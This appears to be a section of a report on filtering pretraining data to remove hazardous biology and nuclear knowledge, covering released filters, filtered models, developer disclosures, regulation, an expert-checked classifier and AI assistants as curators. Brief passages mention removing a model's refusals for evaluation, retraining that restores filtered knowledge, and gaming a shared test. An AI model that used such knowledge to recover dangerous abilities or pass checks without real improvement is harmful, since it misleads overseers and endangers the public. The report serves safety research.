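| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 license and OpenAI's usage policy | Applying a written policy | The policy and a gold set |
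| *BioSafe-Guard* | Access on request; no redistribution | Screening protein-design prompts | A classifier that works on documents |
| *LittleCurriculum Filter* | Public download | Selecting text for young children | Hazard labels and new classifiers |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is available under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use and modification, but the license doesn't help a team decide what to exclude. The risk with *BioSafe-Guard* is that its owners can withdraw access at any time, possibly in the middle of a project.

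The most informative reuse of a released filter is still Minder and colleagues' run of the SafeLM classifier, which showed how often the classifier flagged harmless documents. The biology filter appears to have had no comparable audit on another team's corpus, so a team that reused it would be the first to learn how well it transfers and should set aside time and money to test this.

### Starting from a filtered model

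Downloading a model already trained on filtered data would avoid most of this work. In its *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, EleutherAI lists O'Brien and colleagues' models under an Apache 2.0 license but warns that they are for research rather than deployment. They work only in English, often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions. A team could fine-tune one into an assistant, but it would still be much less capable than ordinary models of the same size.

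OpenAI's gpt-oss is a more practical starting point. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that follow instructions, use tools and carry the same license. OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but this probably didn't reduce the models' biology knowledge much.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored about the same on general benchmarks. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't lower its scores. The two models did about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering brought no "easy wins".

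This is probably the negative result that O'Brien has found hard to reconcile with the positive findings from his own team and from Anthropic, although he did not name the study. The results conflict less than they seem to. The two OpenAI models differed in many ways besides their biology data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of filtering. The known difference in that data was also that some datasets were halved, while O'Brien's team tried to remove every relevant document. Roland and colleagues found that a filter barely works when it misses half the unwanted text, which suggests that halving the data would have little effect.

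Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more reassuringly, that if doubling the biology data made little difference, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. Neither interpretation suggests that the filter removed much, so both are bad news for a team that chose gpt-oss for its filtered data.

The evidence that filtering may not remove an ability is clearer for models of biological sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2, the genome model trained on data that left out many viruses. In one test, the researchers trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activity, without fine-tuning the model. It predicted the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a predictor based on an unfiltered model. The ability was apparently still there in a usable form, even though Evo 2 did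 poorly on ordinary tests. Evo 2 reads DNA rather than prose, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to test a filtered model before relying on its description.

A team that adopts a filtered model also inherits the earlier developer's view of what knowledge is useful. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. If the model lacks the virology knowledge a hospital assistant needs, the team will have to add it through further training or in the prompt.

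### What developers disclose

Developers' reports could serve as instructions for smaller teams, but most contain too little detail about filtering. OpenAI states that it reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for GPT-4o, but it does not give the rule, the threshold or the error rates. It describes GPT-5's filtering even more vaguely, as "advanced data filtering processes" for personal information and a combination of its moderation service and safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content.

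Reflection AI's long report on Beam, a capable open-weight model released in 2026, gives safety filtering a single paragraph. The company removed duplicates, sexual and similar material, and unnecessary personal data, and plans to add detection of individual harms later. Beam therefore seems to have had no dedicated filter for weapons knowledge. The report records how 99 failures in one training run ended, but gives no similarly detailed account of what the safety filter removed or missed.

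The table compares these accounts with two research projects.

| Project | What to remove | Threshold | Error rates | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Subject named, no rule | Not given | Not given | Loose comparison with o4-mini |
| Beam | Broad categories named | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's 2025 experiment | Subject named, six methods described | Several compared | F1 on synthetic documents | Paired models |
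| O'Brien and colleagues | Expert-sorted papers and a labeling prompt | 0.0105 | Precision and recall on a test set | Paired models |

Even the better accounts have gaps, since neither Anthropic nor O'Brien's team measured recall on real web text. A small team can copy their procedures but can't assume their error rates will apply to its own corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies stay silent because details of pretraining are commercially valuable and describing the data might invite copyright lawsuits. These reasons hardly apply to a filter's recall or the share of documents it removed, which reveal little about where the text came from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that model cards often omit the amount of data removed and the compute spent on filtering, which makes it hard to compare methods. Companies may also have safety reasons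 for keeping a detailed filtering rule private, but those don't justify withholding every measurement.

### What laws and codes ask

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they curated their data, including any filtering. It exempts many open-source models from that duty unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act doesn't specify which hazardous documents developers must remove or what recall a filter must reach, so compliance isn't evidence that a filter works.

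Voluntary guidance is more specific about the value of filtering than about how to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) presents data curation as one of the strongest defenses for open-weight models and recommends combining it with other defenses. It acknowledges that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities, or how to reliably identify, at scale, what a filter should remove, so a small team that follows the framework will still have to write its own filtering rule.

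### A classifier checked by nuclear specialists

Specialists can sometimes check a classifier without revealing what makes the material dangerous. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, did this for a classifier that screens conversations with Claude. It does not filter training data, but the procedure could be adapted. It worked as follows:

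1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment.
2. The agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that it could share it without releasing classified information.
3. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and, guided by example prompts from the agency, generated hundreds of test prompts.
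4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

The agency gave Anthropic enough expert judgment to build and correct a classifier, but not the secrets behind that judgment. Anthropic could therefore learn that a label was wrong but not necessarily why, and it would need the agency's help again with any kind of question the indicators didn't cover.

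In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real conversations. If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless. Zero false alarms among 108 prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 3%. At that rate, the classifier would remove nearly 30,000 harmless documents from a corpus of a million.

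The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence of its usefulness than the synthetic test, though it doesn't show how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

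Anthropic used synthetic prompts partly to protect its users' privacy. A team adapting the procedure to training data from public web pages would not have this problem and could send the actual documents to an expert. Secrecy would still be a problem for the agency, because confirming that a particular public document is dangerous might reveal what it knows. The agency could avoid this by reporting only overall error rates.

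A team of three is unlikely to get a year of an agency's attention. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, and hoped that any developer could build similar safeguards in partnership with NNSA. Even with the shared approach, a small developer would still need that partnership.

A shared testing service would suit small teams better. A public agency or non-profit could keep a secret gold set, run each developer's filter on it and return the recall and precision for each subject. The service would have to limit repeated submissions, because a developer could otherwise adjust its filter to pass the test without making it better at finding other documents. The developer would still have to sample its own corpus for unfamiliar kinds of text.

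Outside experts already test finished models. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four automated tests for Wallace and colleagues, including one on solving problems in virology laboratories. On average, the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately trained for dangerous biology performed about as well as its o3 model. A developer can learn from such a test what its model can do, but not which training documents gave it that ability.

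For an ordinary commercial filter, a few days of a specialist's time may be more realistic than a partnership. At five minutes each, reading 200 documents takes about 17 hours. A virologist's time would be better spent on borderline cases and documents the filter kept despite a fairly high score than on random web pages, most of which have nothing to do with virology.

### AI assistants as curators

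A capable AI assistant can draft an exclusion rule, suggest borderline cases and review a sample of a filter's decisions within minutes. There is little direct evidence that current models do these tasks as well as specialists. The main filtering experiments tested language models as labelers, and a model that can apply a policy may not be able to write a good one or identify its gaps.

The indirect evidence is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama for much of the biological work, but that work started with papers that specialists had chosen. Anthropic's prompted classifier did well on synthetic documents but not in a real filter. The models that Alloula and colleagues tested often failed to adjust when the policy changed.

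A model can also know a subject well and still judge it poorly. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss answered written biology questions very well, including ones about practical knowledge that textbooks seldom cover, but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. Deciding whether a methods section would help someone carry out an experiment seems closer to checking a protocol than to answering an exam question. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may match human experts, but a team should check this before relying on one.

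It is harder to know whether the assistant has done the work well. O'Brien can program, so he can recognize many mistakes by the AI agents that run his experiments. Someone who can't read code can at least see that a program has crashed. A team without a virologist has no such signal when an assistant wrongly clears a paper, because the explanation will probably sound reasonable and the filter will run as usual.

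Non-experts can check some of an assistant's work. They can ask it to quote the passage behind each decision, then see whether the passage exists and fits the rule. They can also give it two versions of a document that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as title or tone, and see whether the label changes. Asking assistants from different companies to review each other's work may uncover careless errors, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

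In biology, a team with access to the WMDP papers could run a further test by asking an assistant to write a rule without seeing the papers, then applying that rule to 500 hazardous and 500 general ones. At an average of 10,000 tokens per paper and the price given earlier, having GPT-6 Astra read them would cost about $100, not counting the rule and the output. A poor result would rule the assistant out, but a good result would be less conclusive because the WMDP team used keywords to keep hazardous topics out of the general set, which makes the two groups easier to separate than real borderline documents.

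A better experiment would have AI assistants and specialists write rules for the same subject and apply them to several hundred difficult documents. Other specialists would then judge the decisions without knowing who made them. The experiment should also count how many planted errors each group finds when auditing a filter. It would cost far less than the pretraining experiments, and its results would matter more to teams without curators.

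### Whether packaged tools are enough

The best argument for packaged tools is that O'Brien and colleagues largely relied on them, and their filters still removed much of the targeted knowledge. Losing some harmless documents hardly affected general benchmark scores, so a team that doesn't need its model to know biology can use an imprecise tool. Stephen Casper, who helped lead the project, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

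Casper's statement is stronger than the experiments support, since retraining on the WMDP papers restored some of the knowledge. The success also depended on the tool matching the task unusually well, because the same group of specialists supplied both the papers behind the filter and the questions that tested it. A team filtering for chemical weapons or filtering Portuguese text would not have that match.

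The opposing argument is that a packaged filter appears to succeed whether or not it works. It runs without errors, removes a plausible share of the corpus and leaves general benchmarks unchanged. A team that can't judge the documents may take this as evidence of safety, release the weights and omit other protections, when it might have been more careful had it not filtered at all. Evo 2 and gpt-oss show that even well-funded developers can filter their data and leave much of the relevant ability in place.

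This second argument is stronger when a team wants to claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability. No current tool can support that claim on an untested corpus, and some of the missing expertise doesn't exist anywhere, because researchers still can't predict which documents will teach a model which abilities. The first argument holds when a team has the more modest aim of removing a whole subject its users don't need while keeping its other safeguards. That team can benefit from a crude filter even if it never learns exactly how well the filter worked.
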